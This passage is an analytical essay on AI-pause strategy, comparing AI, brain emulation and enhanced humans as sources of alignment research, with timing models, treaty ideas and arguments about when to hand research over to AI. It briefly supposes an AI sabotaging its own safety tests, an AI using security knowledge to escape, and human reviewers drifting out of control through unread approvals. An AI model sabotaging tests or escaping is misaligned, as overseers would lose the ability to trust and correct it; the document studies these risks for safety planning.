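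Inspectors could make this harder. Carlsmith lists technical aids such as chips that meter how much work a model does, limit its speed, accept connections only from approved machines or prove what a training run contained. But it's difficult to tell from outside whether an AI is studying how models learn to make them safer or cleverer, so inspectors would probably have to read samples of its work.

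Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of good work for AI to learn from and few experts who can grade the AI's attempts. Carlsmith expects this shortage to slow the automation of alignment research. Experts could use a pause to produce more examples. This takes a lot of their time but hardly any computing power, so even a strict regime could permit it.

Emulation needs computing power both for the research and to run the emulations. The largest brain-sized simulation so far used about 14,000 graphics chips, so a regime that limited every site to 1,600 chips would rule out even that. Governments would have to either license a few large sites for emulation or wait for far more efficient hardware. Research on better hardware would undermine the pause.

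Biological enhancement could continue under a near-total ban on AI, since laboratories can grow cells, edit genes and run clinical trials without large AI models. But once the enhanced people start alignment research, they may need capable models to experiment on. Governments could preserve some existing models for them, but this only helps if the faults in those models resemble those of the AI that people eventually build.

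A ban could leave some AI labour available. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to safe current AI. The AI workforce would stay at about the level it had reached when the treaty took effect. A treaty in late 2026 would preserve agents that beat experienced people at alignment problems with a clear score but do poor open-ended research. One signed two years later might preserve a full alignment MVP or come too late to prevent a disaster.

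The choice of labour therefore affects how long a pause can last. The strictest ban is the easiest to check, because almost any large group of working chips would be a violation. It would also destroy chips and close the factories that make them, so a country that broke the agreement would need years to rebuild. But such a ban leaves only people to do the research, and they need the longest pause. A looser regime keeps the fastest researchers at work but leaves every participant able to restart the race.

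### Combining paths and changing course

In the timing model, if AI helped emulations arrive in five years instead of ten, they would finish the job after six years, less than a year later than the slower AI working alone. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, the chance of success would be 66%, higher than for any option in the earlier table. Emulations would still be the best choice if they arrived within about eight years.

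This assumes that people can trust emulations just as much when AI has helped to build them. Using AI to help build emulations would at least be less dangerous than using it for alignment research, which requires thinking about human psychology, game theory and computer security. Knowledge of these subjects would help an AI that was trying to escape, and tracing neurons requires much less of it. Carlsmith agrees that this is an advantage, but notes that today's models have already learned about these subjects in training. Developers would have to train new models on much less of the internet to get the full benefit. He thinks the extra risk of using AI for alignment research is worth taking.

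Evidence from AI research can also change how much restraint there is. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, a government that expects its rival to wait values waiting at 63 and racing at 100 times the chance of survival, so it should wait only if it puts the risk from racing above 37%. Suppose it puts the risk at 20%, and AI researchers then catch a new model sabotaging its own safety tests. If this raises the government's estimate to 50%, it has a reason to wait.

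Discovering that an AI is dangerous would make governments more willing to wait. It would also make AI labour less attractive, so people would need that extra time to use a slower but more trusted source of labour. An AI that passed every test would be more useful and would weaken the case for waiting. Both responses are reasonable if the evidence is sound. A false alarm would waste years, but false reassurance would be much worse, because people would give up restraint and start relying on a dangerous AI at the same time.

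Rival governments also have to believe the evidence. China might suspect an American company of staging a failure to slow China down, and the United States might suspect a Chinese company of the same. An experiment that each side can repeat on its own models would be far more persuasive than a transcript. Carlsmith expects AI research to be useful for finding such evidence even if it never produces an alignment MVP.

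Technologies that take a long time to develop need an early start if people are to be able to switch to them later. Suppose everybody relies on AI when a pause begins, but after five years the AI fails its tests for reasons nobody can fix. If scientists have been developing emulation all along, emulations arrive in year 10 and the whole job takes 10.7 years. If they start only after the AI fails, emulations arrive in year 15 and the job takes 15.3 years. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, the late start lowers the chance of success by about a fifth. This is a good reason to fund emulation and adult enhancement now, even for people who expect AI to do the work. The emulation field is still so small that the early stages would cost very little compared with AI development.

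People should also decide beforehand what would make them change their plans. By the time an AI fails its tests, companies will have spent a great deal on it and many researchers will depend on it every day, so both will be tempted to explain the failure away. A regulator could set the test, the passing score and the number of retries before anyone knows the result, as medical regulators often require for drug trials.

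### When should people hand over?

Carlsmith argues that people could keep checking the work of AIs doing research even after the AIs became considerably better than any human. Checking takes time, and how much time people have depends on how much AI development is restrained.

In the timing model, suppose that research goes 4.6 times as fast as before while people check the important steps, and 14.5 times as fast once they stop. Handing off at the start would then save 2.8 years. With a 5% yearly chance of collapse, this is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of sound work by less than about 13% in relative terms, for example from 80% to no less than 69%. Starting from the same 80%, the chance of sound work must stay above about 78% if the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, but only above 43% if it is 20%. A company with only a few months may therefore be right to hand over to an AI that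 a government with a secure ten-year treaty should reject.

Greenblatt likewise expects hand-off under Plan C to be fast and perhaps rather makeshift. The danger is that hand-off happens without anyone deciding on it. Reviewers with too much to read will approve more and more work unread, until they have no real influence on the research. A company that had chosen a date for hand-off would at least have tested the AI for the job and kept some time in reserve.

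In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI, not only alignment research. The AIs would have to be aligned, coherent and well tested, with values that change as they reflect on philosophy. Letting their values change is attractive because people's present values may contain serious mistakes, which an AI that could never change its mind would preserve.

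But changing values also make the tests less useful. A test in 2035 can't show what an AI will want after the equivalent of centuries of reflection. Emulations have the same problem, but people would find an AI's changes of mind even harder to judge because they have no experience of how such a mind develops. AI 2040 is more cautious here because human governments keep control of ordinary policy after the hand-over.

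People can also hand alignment research over to AI gradually. They could stop checking routine experiments first, and stop reviewing the assessments used to decide whether to build a more capable AI last. Since most of the work is routine, this would save much of the time while keeping human judgement for the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

### Should everyone work on a ban?

Some people who want a long ban think safety advocates should work on little else. Carlsmith thinks this is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's position, although he notes that Yudkowsky has also supported interpretability research. If people at their present level of ability can't align superintelligence, and AI can't safely help them, then only a ban lasting decades, rather than alignment research, can save anyone.

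There are also reasons that don't depend on such pessimism. "Shut it all down" is a simpler demand than a system of checkpoints, and may be closer to what many supporters of restraint want. Plans to use AI for safety can give companies an excuse to keep building more capable AI. They can also make people complacent, because the thought that AI will solve the problem is comforting. Alignment research can also speed up AI development, since methods that make a model follow instructions better also make it a better product.

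Carlsmith accepts that companies may use the idea as cover, but thinks people should separate the question of whether a plan would work from the question of how others might misuse it. He shares the worry about complacency, and says people need detailed plans for what they will do themselves before AI takes over any of the work. He is less concerned about speeding up AI, because companies already spend so much on capabilities that safety researchers add little. This last reply is weaker where safety researchers work on the methods companies most want, such as ways to train AI on tasks that are hard to mark.

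His main objection to working only on a ban is that alignment research could determine whether humanity survives in many realistic futures, with or without much restraint. The disagreement depends on whether campaigning would raise the chance of survival by more than the loss of research would lower it. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving with a long ban and a 20% chance without one, and that a ban is 10% likely. If a group of alignment researchers switched to campaigning and raised the chance of a ban by one percentage point, the chance of survival would rise by 0.6 points. If losing their research lowered the chance of survival without a ban from 20% to 19%, the overall chance would fall by 0.9 points, so they should keep doing research.

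Now suppose that the chance of survival without a ban is only 2%, and would fall to 1.9% if they left. Switching would then add nearly 0.8 points and subtract less than 0.1, so they should campaign. All these numbers are invented, but the example shows that two people who agree about how likely a ban is can still disagree about what to work on, if they have different views of how much alignment research achieves without one.

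The calculation overstates the case for campaigning in two ways. It leaves out the value of alignment research during a ban, when someone still has to do the work that the ban makes time for. It also assumes that a good machine-learning researcher would be an equally good campaigner. But a law that a few thousand people helped to pass could slow every company in a country, whereas a safety method helps only if companies use it.

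Present evidence doesn't support the near-certainty that would justify working only on a ban. AI systems have already found better remedies for known faults than experienced people did, and nobody knows how far such methods will go. The evidence doesn't justify leaving restraint to others either, because most of the options compared here need more time than developers will give voluntarily. Some work also helps with both alignment and restraint. For example, catching an AI sabotaging a safety test would show engineers a fault to fix and give legislators a reason to act.
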